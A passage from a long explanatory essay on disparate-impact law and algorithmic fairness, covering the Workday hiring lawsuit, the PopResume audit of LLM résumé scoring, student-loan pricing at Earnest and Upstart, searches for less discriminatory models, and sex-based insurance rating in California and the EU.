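Workday objected that employers can switch its AI features off and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin replied that the plaintiffs were challenging one recommendation system, and that they could use statistics to test its overall effect even if that effect varied between employers. An applicant's qualifications are not part of the first step of a disparate impact case. Workday could argue later that any gap came from employers' own preferences.

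In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, so a higher court could still end this part of the case. Lin dismissed the claims under California law and one plaintiff's physical disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs responded that Workday designs and controls its tools from its California headquarters.

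Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. At a hearing, Lin called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June she let the California claims proceed, as Morgan reported in *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* (2026).

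By December 2026 the court had not decided whether the tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. On November 10 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

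Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also notes that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This second argument is weak. People join such a lawsuit because employers keep rejecting them, so their declarations would contain many rejections from both kinds of employer whether or not the tools discriminated. A useful comparison would need results for all applicants, by age and race, at both kinds of employer.

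### Who must prove that an input is job related?

Lin has not yet had to decide whether any of the tools' inputs are job-related. At the second step of the burden-shifting test, the employer must prove this for the specific position, which is difficult when one model scores applicants for thousands of positions. Suppose a tool lowers the scores of applicants who have been out of work for a year. A hospital might show that nurses make more mistakes after a long break, while a warehouse finds no difference among its packers. The pathway through employment gaps would then be justified for the nurses but not for the packers.

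If Workday is legally an employer, it may have to prove job-relatedness itself, but Lin has not ruled on that either. Workday knows more about how the model works, while its customers know what each job requires and how well the people they hired have done it, so neither could easily prove job-relatedness alone. A reasonable division would make the vendor justify what it builds into the tool for every customer and each employer justify the settings it chooses. Workday's argument that customers configure the features themselves would then protect it only for those settings.

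The defence to an age claim is also different. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the employer must prove it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, but need not prove business necessity. The same input could therefore be lawful when older applicants challenge it and unlawful when Black applicants do.

### How PopResume separates qualifications from proxies

In March 2026, Yu and colleagues released PopResume, a set of 60,884 invented résumés for measuring how much race and sex affect screening decisions through each pathway. Real résumés seldom record race or sex. Earlier tests often added a name or label to a résumé and then varied that name or label. This can show whether the name or label affects the decision, but it breaks the usual links between sex, race, schooling and work.

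To keep those links, Yu and colleagues started with the sex, race, age, state and education of working people aged 18 to 44 in a 2023 Census Bureau survey. They predicted years of work experience using another survey, which follows households over time. They drew first names by sex and age, and surnames by race, from government records. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools. The résumés cover nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

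Yu and colleagues treat education and experience as job qualifications, and name and address as demographic proxies. They call the path through qualifications "business necessity" and the path through proxies "redlining". As in the Berkeley case, the size of each effect depends on whether the analyst changes the qualifications or the proxies first, so they average the results from the two orders.

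For a comparison of men with women, let S(q, p) be the average score when the direct influence of sex is that of a man, the qualifications are those of sex q, and the proxies are those of sex p. Then:

Qualification effect = ½ × {[S(man, man) − S(woman, man)] + [S(man, woman) − S(woman, woman)]}

Proxy effect = ½ × {[S(man, man) − S(man, woman)] + [S(woman, man) − S(woman, woman)]}

Suppose S(man, man) is 70, S(woman, man) is 66, S(man, woman) is 68 and S(woman, woman) is 60. Changing qualifications from women's to men's adds 4 points with men's proxies and 8 with women's, so the qualification effect is the average, 6. Changing proxies from women's to men's adds 2 points with men's qualifications and 6 with women's, so the proxy effect is 4. The two effects add up to the full indirect effect of 10 points. An employer who wanted to attribute more of the gap to qualifications could defend using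 8 instead of the average just as well.

### What the models did

Yu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite score text résumés. The same Gemini model, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2 and GPT-4o scored images of the résumés, with and without an AI-generated photo of the applicant. Each model received a job description and scored the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Five jobs, three formats, four models per format, and separate tests for sex and race made 120 cases. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a Workday product.

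The table gives some of the results for sex, in points. Positive numbers favour men, and "n.s." marks an estimate that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| Model and job | Total | Direct | Through proxies | Through qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, teachers | 1.0 | 0.1 (n.s.) | 0.1 (n.s.) | 0.8 |
| Llama, software developers | 1.2 | −0.1 (n.s.) | −1.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | 0.0 (n.s.) | −0.9 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
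| Gemini, accountants, text | 1.1 | 5.3 | −6.2 | 2.0 |
| InternVL2, construction labourers, no photo | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 (n.s.) |
| InternVL2, construction labourers, photo | 7.2 | 7.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

An auditor who compared only average scores would find no problem with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of software developers, because the direct and indirect effects offset each other. Yu and colleagues found 6 such cases among the 120. Influence passed through both qualifications and proxies in 53 cases, only through qualifications in 6, and only through proxies in another 6.

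Most effects were a few points or less, though a small difference can matter if an employer interviews only the highest scorers. The largest direct effect appeared when InternVL2 received photos of construction labourers. Adding photos noticeably strengthened the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

The direct effects without photos are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumés did not state race or sex, and concluded that the models had inferred these attributes from items such as names. But an effect that passes through a name is a proxy effect by their own definition. Under the rules that generated the résumés, sex could affect a model's output only through the name, state, education and experience, so its true direct effect should be zero.

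The way the researchers grouped names probably explains part of this. They sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, so differences within a group could look like a direct effect of sex. Very few men have female-typical names, which also makes the two effects hard to separate. Gemini's results for accountants, 5.3 points in one direction and 6.2 in the other, seem to result from this difficulty. They combine to about 1 point against men, a more believable figure for the influence of names and addresses. The researchers have not yet tested whether their method can recover a bias deliberately built into a model.

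### A gap in employment

The split itself is also open to dispute. According to HR Dive, the *Mobley* plaintiffs allege in their amended complaint that Workday's tools use gaps in employment, which are often linked to conditions such as cancer and asthma. An employer may treat a gap as a matter of qualifications because it suggests that someone's skills are out of date, but an applicant who stopped work for cancer treatment would see it as a proxy for illness.

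Suppose a program deducts 10 points for an employment gap of a year or more and adds 2 points for each year of experience. Half of the applicants with a history of serious illness have such a gap, compared with a fifth of the others, and they average one year less experience. The gap rule lowers their average score by 3 points relative to the others (30% × 10), and the experience rule lowers it by another 2.

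| Where the auditor puts the gap | Through qualifications | Through proxies | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | 5 | 0 | The whole difference is permitted |
| Proxies | 2 | 3 | More than half the difference is forbidden |

The program, the applicants and their scores are the same in both rows. Evidence about the job could narrow the dispute. Suppose people returning from a gap do worse at this job by enough to justify a deduction of 4 points but not 10. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's condition for permitted pathways, the gap rule could then account for 1.2 points of the difference (30% × 4), and the other 1.8 would be excessive. To work this out, an auditor needs records of how people performed after they were hired, not just résumés and scores.

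PopResume has no separate variable for employment gaps. Three years out of work just means three fewer years of experience, which counts as a qualification. A penalty for years lost to illness or childcare would therefore count as permitted. Yu and colleagues call their split "one plausible operationalization" and invite others to regroup the variables, but an analyst who wanted to treat gaps separately would first have to add a variable for them. Address raises a similar problem, since PopResume records only the state, and a postcode would usually carry much more information about race.

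### What such an audit could contribute in court

Researchers running an audit of this kind know the sex, race and age of every invented applicant, which is one clear advantage over the evidence in *Mobley*. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Workday's filing, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over do not include it. In 2025 Lin suggested estimating age from graduation years to find the people to notify, but the plaintiffs say those same entries could reveal age to the tools. Removing graduation years from applications might therefore reduce discrimination while also making it harder to detect.

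PopResume would need changes before it could help with the current claims. It contains no information about disability, and its applicants are all under 45, while the age claim concerns people aged 40 and over.

Workday's tools are also harder to access than the models Yu and colleagues tested. Anyone can download or pay to use those models, whereas Workday's tools run inside its customers' hiring systems, under each customer's settings. A court can order access that an outside researcher could not get. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Workday's contracts allow it to open applicants' confidential data under a court order, and that it can retrieve past Candidate Skills Match ratings if the customer consents.

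An expert with access to the tool could submit invented résumés for real job postings, changing only the graduation year. This would test whether that sign of age affects the tool's output, without needing real applicants' birth dates. It would not show whether the tool had scored any particular plaintiff, which Workday now disputes.

Proving that an input is related to a particular job is the hardest part of an audit. PopResume contains no measure of job performance and treats education as a qualification in all five occupations, including construction labour. That classification would also have permitted the diploma rule that the Supreme Court rejected in *Griggs*. Once a court has ruled on an input for a given job, an analyst can classify the input accordingly and recalculate both effects.

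## Student lending: using a college's default rate to price a loan

Derek Mobley argues that the name of his college could reveal his race to a hiring program. Some lenders have instead judged applicants partly on how well other people from the same college repaid their student loans. The US Department of Education publishes a measure of this, the cohort default rate, for individual colleges. Race influences which college a person attends, the college's default rate enters the lender's model, and the model affects whether the applicant gets a loan and at what interest rate.

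Unlike a diploma, which describes its holder, a college's cohort default rate describes former students whom the applicant may never have met. Two people with the same income, debts and payment history can therefore receive different terms because they attended different colleges. The usual defence is that young applicants often have little credit history, and information about their education may help a lender predict whether they will repay.

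In 2007 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, compared the practice to redlining, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). In 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, barred the lender Sallie Mae from using default rates. Critics worry most about historically Black colleges, which make up 3% of four-year colleges but produce 27% of the country's Black graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

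### Does the college predict default, or does race?

Suppose 80% of students at College H are Black and 20% are white, while College N has the opposite proportions. The published default rates are 9% for H and 6% for N. At least two situations could produce those default rates.

| | College H | College N |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1: Black graduates who default | 10% | 10% |
| Situation 1: white graduates who default | 5% | 5% |
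| Situation 2: Black graduates who default | 9% | 6% |
| Situation 2: white graduates who default | 9% | 6% |
| Published rate in both situations | 9% | 6% |

In the first situation, the college predicts default only because it indicates race. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, calls this a close proxy: a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected attribute. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, using a close proxy is generally disparate treatment. In the second situation, the college predicts default equally well within each race, so it is not a close proxy, but using it may still have a disparate impact.

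Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, describes a way to test whether a variable predicts default only as a proxy for something else. In the paper's example, a bank's model predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. When a statistician adds marital status, those two variables no longer help predict default, which shows they were only proxies for divorce. A lender could run the same test on colleges by adding race to its model, but outside the mortgage market lenders usually don't know an applicant's race and have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

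Passing this test would not by itself make the pathway acceptable. College H's graduates might default more often because the state gave their college less money than it gave other colleges. People could then disagree about whether a lender should use the default rate, just as they disagree about using a diploma when schools are unequal.

### Massachusetts bans two inputs at Earnest

In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a private student loan company. The state's Attorney General announced the settlement in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) and set out the terms in the *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Until September 13, 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the cohort default rate. Staff had chosen the model's inputs and weights themselves, hypothesizing that these would predict default.

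The attorney general alleged that the default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in approvals and in loan terms, and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Applicants would have struggled to discover this, because employees picked the reasons for a rejection from a drop-down menu, and versions of that menu lacked some of the educational inputs that lowered scores. Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law.

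Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the cohort default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model. The document gives no figures for the size of the disparity or for how well the default rate predicted repayment, so readers cannot use it to test whether business necessity justified using the rate. The $2.5 million payment also covered other allegations, including that Earnest automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card.

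The ban covers two inputs but not the whole pathway from race through college. Earnest could replace the default rate with the average income of a college's graduates, which might produce a similar gap. The main safeguard is that Earnest must test its models every year, and the attorney general is entitled to see the data. The settlement doesn't bind other lenders, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

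### Upstart changes how it uses colleges

Upstart, an online lending platform, uses graduates' average income in its model, which assesses and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. Until 2020 the model grouped colleges by the average admission test scores of their incoming students.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published loan quotes from Upstart's website for an imaginary 24-year-old New Yorker who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt. The group kept details such as income and savings the same and changed the college. A graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, would have paid $3,499 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that about half of the price differences arose because its model and the credit report behind the quotes had both changed during the testing.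 The group disputes this, and Upstart's explanation would still leave about half of the differences unexplained.

Upstart then stopped using test scores, grouped colleges by graduates' income instead, and added an adjustment for minority-serving colleges, which it defines as those where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so Upstart treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000.

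This adjustment blocks part of the pathway through college without using any applicant's race. But the 80% threshold is abrupt, so a college where 70% of students are Black gets no adjustment.

In December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the civil rights organisation NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund appointed Relman Colfax to monitor the model. The firm found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, although its method could not examine combinations of inputs that form inside the model. It also found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The firm applied a stricter version of the four-fifths rule, under which this gap required a search for a less discriminatory alternative.

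### How much accuracy should Upstart give up?

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares the existing model with two alternatives. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score, which covers defaults and early repayments because both affect what investors earn.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score (higher is worse) | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
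| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 90% |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete. The firm instead recommended a general rule for future updates, which Upstart refused to adopt. They disagreed about how to compare two models.

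An invented example shows the difference. Upstart tests a model on several batches of past loans and averages the results. Suppose the existing model and an alternative produce these error scores:

| Batch | Existing model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 995 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,015 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

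Relman Colfax looked at how much the existing model's results vary. In this example, the average has a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the time another set of batches would give an average between 990 and 1,010. The alternative's average of 1,005 is inside that range, so it would be good enough under the firm's rule. The standard error for Upstart's real model was also 10 points, which is why Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed.

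Upstart compared the models batch by batch. In the example, the alternative is worse in every batch, by an average of 5 points with a standard error of only 0.3. Under Upstart's rule, the alternative is clearly less accurate and fails.

Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, because a difficult batch raises both models' scores and the effect cancels out. But it does not show whether a 5-point loss matters to anyone. The monitor's range is also a poor measure of that, because it depends on the amount of testing. Relman Colfax estimated that testing 15 batches would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5 on either side, but a 4.8-point loss would cost investors the same amount with either range.

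The firm had more direct evidence that small losses in performance may not matter. It trained two simplified models on older loans, and the less discriminatory one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years. On loans from the following quarter, it was only 0.4 points worse and did better in two of five batches. However, the firm had used some of the later data to choose the model's inputs. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone, so it was presumably worse at predicting early repayment.

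The profit figures favour Upstart, but they depend on the assumption that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, and Relman Colfax found that the model predicted too many defaults. Upstart normally requires a gain of at least 1 point before it adopts an update, because updating costs money. This threshold makes 4.8 points hard to dismiss as trivial, but it also suggests that Upstart could accept losing a fraction of a point.

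Some other lenders set a tolerance in advance. If they would keep using a model after its performance dropped by 5%, they also accept an alternative that performs 5% worse. This seems more defensible than either side's rule, because the lender has already shown how large a drop in performance it will accept.

Nearly every alternative to a finely tuned model will perform slightly worse, so a rule that accepts no loss in performance would reject nearly all of them. Relman Colfax warned in the final report of its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) that under such a rule even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

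### Who had the power to decide

The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) called for the monitor to find alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but did not define "maintain". The monitor made the final decision on what its reports recommended, and Upstart promised to adopt the recommendations. In return, the two advocacy groups promised not to sue Upstart under the lending laws while the agreement lasted.

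If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and sue under those laws, but they could not ask a court to enforce the agreement itself. The monitor could therefore only recommend a tolerance, and Upstart kept its own rule unless a judge or regulator intervened.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart "no-action letters" in 2017 and 2020. The 2020 letter shielded Upstart from fair-lending charges over its algorithm until 2022, when the CFPB ended the protection at Upstart's request because the company wanted to change its models.

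The monitorship ended in March 2024 without a ruling on the tolerance. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024) quotes an Upstart executive as saying that the company's own measures achieve "the same fairness objectives" as the monitor's. Relman Colfax had not verified this. A lawyer for the Legal Defense Fund called for more guidance from regulators. The official commentary on the federal credit regulation referred only to whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" with less disparity. In 2026 the government withdrew the regulation's disparate impact provisions.

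### Many models are almost equally accurate

Training a model usually involves some random choices, such as which past loans to use and in what order. Repeating the training can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different decisions about individuals and groups. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. If they all received one, 80 people in group A and 70 in group B would repay. The lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default.

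| | Existing model | Alternative P | Alternative Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 75 (5 default) | 71 (5 default) | 71 (5 default) |
| Group B approved | 55 (5 default) | 59 (5 default) | 67 (9 default) |
| Gap in approvals | 20 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Profit | $80,000 | $80,000 | $68,000 |

Alternative P reduces the gap at no cost to the lender. Alternative Q reduces it much further and is just as accurate if every mistake counts equally. With Q, however, the lender makes more bad loans and earns 15% less. Whether Q is a less discriminatory alternative depends on which measure of performance a court accepts.

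*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that no definition of such an algorithm will work if it is based only on measured accuracy and disparity. By the time of a trial, a plaintiff may have the lender's original data and the records of everyone who has applied since. The plaintiff could propose a rule that approves exactly those people in the original data who repaid, and approves everyone in the later records. This rule would have perfect accuracy on the original data and no disparity on the later records, but would be useless for lending.

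Engineers normally detect such a rule by testing it on data that played no part in its design, but a court may have no such data left. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the court must project how an alternative would perform on future applicants and hold the alternative to a standard of reasonableness. For example, a judge could be suspicious of a proposed model far more complicated than the lender's. This gives courts some discretion, but a purely numerical test would let a plaintiff win with a model that nobody could use.

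They also prove that finding the model with the smallest gap at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. This would be a weak reason for lenders not to search, because the law only requires an alternative to be better, not the best. In some of the researchers' tests, simple random retraining reduced the gap on new data without any loss of performance.

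### When a lender can stop searching

A lender could keep retraining forever in the hope of a slightly smaller gap. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for stopping:

Stop when: value of a one-point reduction in the gap × expected reduction from one more model ≤ cost of training that model

Suppose each new model costs $500 and the lender values each percentage-point reduction in the gap at $50,000. Every model is accurate enough to use, and the models' gaps are spread evenly between 8 and 12 points. If the best model so far has a gap of 9 points, the next one has a 25% chance of beating it, by half a point on average. The expected reduction is 0.125 points, worth $6,250, so the lender should continue. Once the best gap is 8.2 points, the next model has a 5% chance of improving on it, by 0.1 points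 on average. That is worth $250, less than the model's cost, so the lender can stop.

A real lender does not know how the gaps are spread. The procedure calculates an upper limit on the expected reduction from the models trained so far, and this limit holds with high probability even though the lender checks it after each model. The lender can then show a court that further retraining was unlikely to reduce the gap much. In tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10.

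This answers the complaint that a search has no natural end, but only for repetitions of one training process. Different inputs or better data might reduce the gap much more. The result also depends on valuing a percentage point at $50,000. In the example, a lender that valued it at $1,000 could stop at a gap of 9 points, because the expected reduction would be worth only $125. A court would have to check that value as well as the calculation.

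### The accuracy lost by closing one pathway

The search for alternatives compares whole models, so a smaller gap at Upstart could have come from changes that had nothing to do with colleges. Plečko and Bareinboim's measure of lost accuracy instead applies to one pathway at a time. They call it the path-specific excess loss:

Path-specific excess loss = average prediction error after closing the pathway − average prediction error before closing it

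The order of the changes matters here too, so the results are averaged over the possible orders. The separate losses then add up to the total loss from closing every pathway.

Suppose two groups of equal size apply for loans. In group A, 20% of applicants attended high-default colleges, and in group B, 60% did. In both groups, 10% of applicants from those colleges default, compared with 4% of other applicants. A model that uses the college predicts an average default rate of 5.2% for group A and 7.6% for group B. A model that ignores it predicts 6.4% for everyone.

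| Prediction | Gap between groups | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the college | 2.4 points | 0.0590 |
| Ignores the college | 0 | 0.0599 |
| Compares the college with the average for the applicant's group | 0 | 0.0592 |

The excess loss from closing the pathway is about 0.0009, or 1.5% of the original error. The larger this number, the stronger the lender's defense against a plaintiff that using the college is a business necessity. The number concerns the specific input in dispute, unlike the comparison of Upstart's models. But the court would still need to decide how much added error a lender should tolerate, and a 1.5% rise in squared error may reduce profit by much more or less than 1.5%.

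The method in the last row closes the gap at about a sixth of the cost, because it keeps the differences between colleges within each group. But it predicts an 11.2% default rate for a group A applicant from a high-default college and 8.8% for a group B applicant from the same college. Plečko and Bareinboim's definition and the lending laws both exclude this method because its predictions depend directly on group.

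### Unrecorded causes in credit data

Good predictions alone are not enough to determine how much of a gap between groups runs through a particular pathway. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) studied 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State from 2022. Lenders' rejection rate was 7.9 percentage points higher for Black applicants. About 77% of this gap, or 6.1 points, ran through financial mediators such as income and debt-to-income ratio. The remaining 1.8 points were a direct effect, which Rajamanickam interprets as a minimum estimate of direct discrimination.

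Rajamanickam warns that unrecorded causes can bias such a split, as they could at Berkeley. Inherited wealth, pay discrimination by employers or a lack of investment in a neighbourhood could affect both the mediators and the decision. If race tends to raise Black applicants' debts, those who still have a low debt ratio may be unusually likely to have family money, which also helps them get a mortgage. Comparing them with white applicants who have the same debt ratio would then make direct discrimination look smaller than it is.

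The study tries to avoid this by comparing the groups' overall distributions of income and debt, without imagining what each person's finances would have been. But its proof treats the recorded rejection rate at a given debt ratio as the effect of that ratio, which is correct only if no unrecorded factor affects both the ratio and the rejection rate. The 77% figure therefore depends on the assumption that the warning calls into question.

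The problem would be at least as serious for colleges. Family wealth helps people attend colleges with low default rates and repay their loans. If the data omit wealth, an analyst will attribute some of its effect on repayment to the college.

### Should the lender or the plaintiff search?

In court, the plaintiff has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but many researchers and advocates want lenders to search for one before they use a model, because lenders control how the model is trained. Fagan is sceptical because a lender has little reason to look hard for evidence that its own model is unlawful. He thinks plaintiffs are in the best position to hold lenders accountable, provided they can get the data for testing.

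The Upstart case suggests that data access alone is not enough. Relman Colfax had Upstart's cooperation and a budget of up to $1.75 million, but Upstart replaced the model before the firm finished its analysis. An ordinary borrower would be even less able to keep up. It makes more sense for the lender to search each time it updates a model and to keep the rejected versions, so that a regulator or plaintiff can check the work. The stopping rule could help with that check.

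It is less clear how much a lender must spend. Hays and colleagues point out that in 2020 the federal housing department said firms need not accept an alternative with "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail merely because it costs somewhat more. These statements are compatible, but they leave a wide range between a somewhat higher cost and a materially greater one, and the 3.6% loss of expected profit for Upstart's partners could count as either.

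### Can a lender use race data in the search?

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions and warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". The case did not concern lending, and Fagan notes that universities can still recruit using neutral factors that correlate with race. But the warning raises doubts about a lender that trains 60 models and picks one because of its approval rates by race.

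Legal scholars disagreed about this before the ruling. Fagan cites Pauline Kim's view that some ways of removing bias from a model are not discrimination at all and need no special justification. Jason Bent argued that methods that take race into account need the same justification as affirmative action.

The legal risk depends on how the lender uses the data. Measuring the gap does not change anyone's loan. Entering an applicant's race into the model is disparate treatment, and the cheapest way of closing the gap in the college example would require it. The legal position is less certain when a lender chooses between finished models, because the chosen model applies the same formula to every applicant, but the lender selected it partly for its racial results.

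The best argument for allowing this choice comes from *Ricci*, which did not rule out designing a fair exam in advance. Picking a model before people apply is similar to designing an exam before people take it. If the law forbade the choice, lenders could be liable for missing an alternative they were not allowed to look for.

Opponents can point to the reverse case, in which a lender rejects an equally accurate model because it approves too many Black applicants. That lender would clearly be discriminating, even though the model it used instead applied one formula to everyone. Anyone defending the search must therefore treat reducing a disparity differently from creating one, and the 2023 ruling makes courts less likely to accept that distinction.

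Fagan proposes that a lender choosing between two equally accurate models use the one whose inputs are weaker proxies for race. This avoids choosing a model by its approval rates, but it might not reduce the gap, since Relman Colfax found a gap at Upstart without finding any close proxies. Upstart's adjustment for minority-serving colleges carries more legal risk than choosing between finished models. It changes how the model treats a college because of its students' race, though it does not use the applicant's own race.

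## Insurance pricing: laws that list the permitted rating factors

Upstart and its monitor never agreed on when a lender must replace a model. Car insurers in California have less to argue about, because the state's voters decided in 1988 which facts about a driver may affect the price of a policy. Insurers call such facts rating factors. The voters' measure, Proposition 103, names three and ranks them by importance:

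1. The driver's safety record
2. The number of miles driven each year
3. The number of years of driving experience

The elected insurance commissioner may add other rating factors that have a "substantial relationship to the risk of loss". Under the text on FindLaw, using any factor without approval is unfair discrimination, even if it predicts claims well. The law also forbids one factor by name, the lack of earlier car insurance.

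A protected attribute that is not on the list can affect a premium only through the listed factors. If mileage is listed and men drive more miles than women, the law permits insurers to charge men more on average. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits of the 1980s wanted a similar arrangement. According to *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022), they argued that women's claims cost less because women drove fewer miles, so insurers should charge for mileage instead of using sex as a rough substitute for it.

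### How the ranking limits each factor

California's regulations require every optional factor to have less weight than driving experience, where weight measures how much a factor changes premiums. If an insurer's formula gives experience a weight of 0.15 and location a weight of 0.20, the insurer must reduce location's effect or increase experience's effect until location has the smaller weight.

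California's rules limit how much influence a permitted factor may have, unlike the definitions that Grabowicz and colleagues criticised. The limit comes from the voters' ranking of the factors rather than from claims data, so if location predicts claims better than driving experience does, some drivers in safe areas will pay more than they cost to insure.

The ranking also took a long time to enforce. In 2006, 18 years after the vote, the state was still giving insurers two years to make their optional factors comply. Yet *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors* (Hunstad, 1995) had already compared two ways of measuring weight in a simulation of the California market and found no large difference in their overall impact.

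Location is subject to a further limit because it can indicate race. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* cites a 2017 analysis of large American insurers, which found that average liability premiums were 10% higher in zip codes associated with minority populations. Under the California Insurance Code, location alone does not justify a higher price, and a rating area must cover at least 20 square miles. An insurer therefore can't single out a few streets, but a large segregated district could still be its own rating area.

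### Removing sex from California's list

Sex was an approved optional factor for about 30 years. In October 2018 Commissioner Dave Jones proposed removing it, and the change took effect on January 1, 2019. The California Department of Insurance's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2018) argues that the link between sex and risk no longer appeared substantial. Some insurers found women riskier and others found men riskier, and phone use at the wheel, a major cause of accidents, did not differ by sex. Insurers also had no data for pricing nonbinary drivers, whom the state was about to recognise on driving licences. Finally, the department wanted prices to depend on things drivers can control.

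The department forecast these average changes in premiums, using the filings of 17 insurers with 64% of the market:

| Years of driving experience | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +6.0% (+$59) | −5.4% (−$59) |
| 4 to 8 | +2.8% (+$27) | −2.6% (−$27) |
| 9 or more | −0.7% (−$7) | +0.7% (+$7) |
| All drivers | −0.1% (−$1) | +0.1% (+$1) |

This forecast fits poorly with the department's first reason. It implies that insurers had been charging new male drivers about 12% more than new female drivers, which is not trivial. The gap was small only among experienced drivers, and in that group women paid slightly more. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) also reported studies in which women over 25 often paid more than men with all other factors the same. The argument about control is stronger, although a new driver cannot choose to have ten years of experience.

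The department also required each insurer to file a revised formula that removed sex, kept the total premium the same and did not change any factor that the insurer had not combined with sex. Insurers therefore could not refit their formulas in this filing. In the hiring example, refitting brought the penalty back. Insurers could propose other changes later, but only with approved factors.

### The European ban and what insurers may still use

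In the European Union, a court decided whether insurers could use sex to set prices. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states exempt insurers if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer organisation, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of this exemption for life insurance.

In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the European Court of Justice struck down the exemption for sex-based pricing with effect from December 21, 2012. The directive treated men and women as being in comparable situations, and the court held that an exemption with no end date worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. The court did not find the statistics wrong, so an insurer would have to ignore sex even if it could prove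 that sex predicts claims. California's insurance commissioner could put sex back on the list by regulation, but the European court relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ordinary legislation cannot override.

The ruling closed the direct pathway. In the notation of *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026), where π is the premium and x stands for all the other rating factors:

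π(x, man) = π(x, woman)

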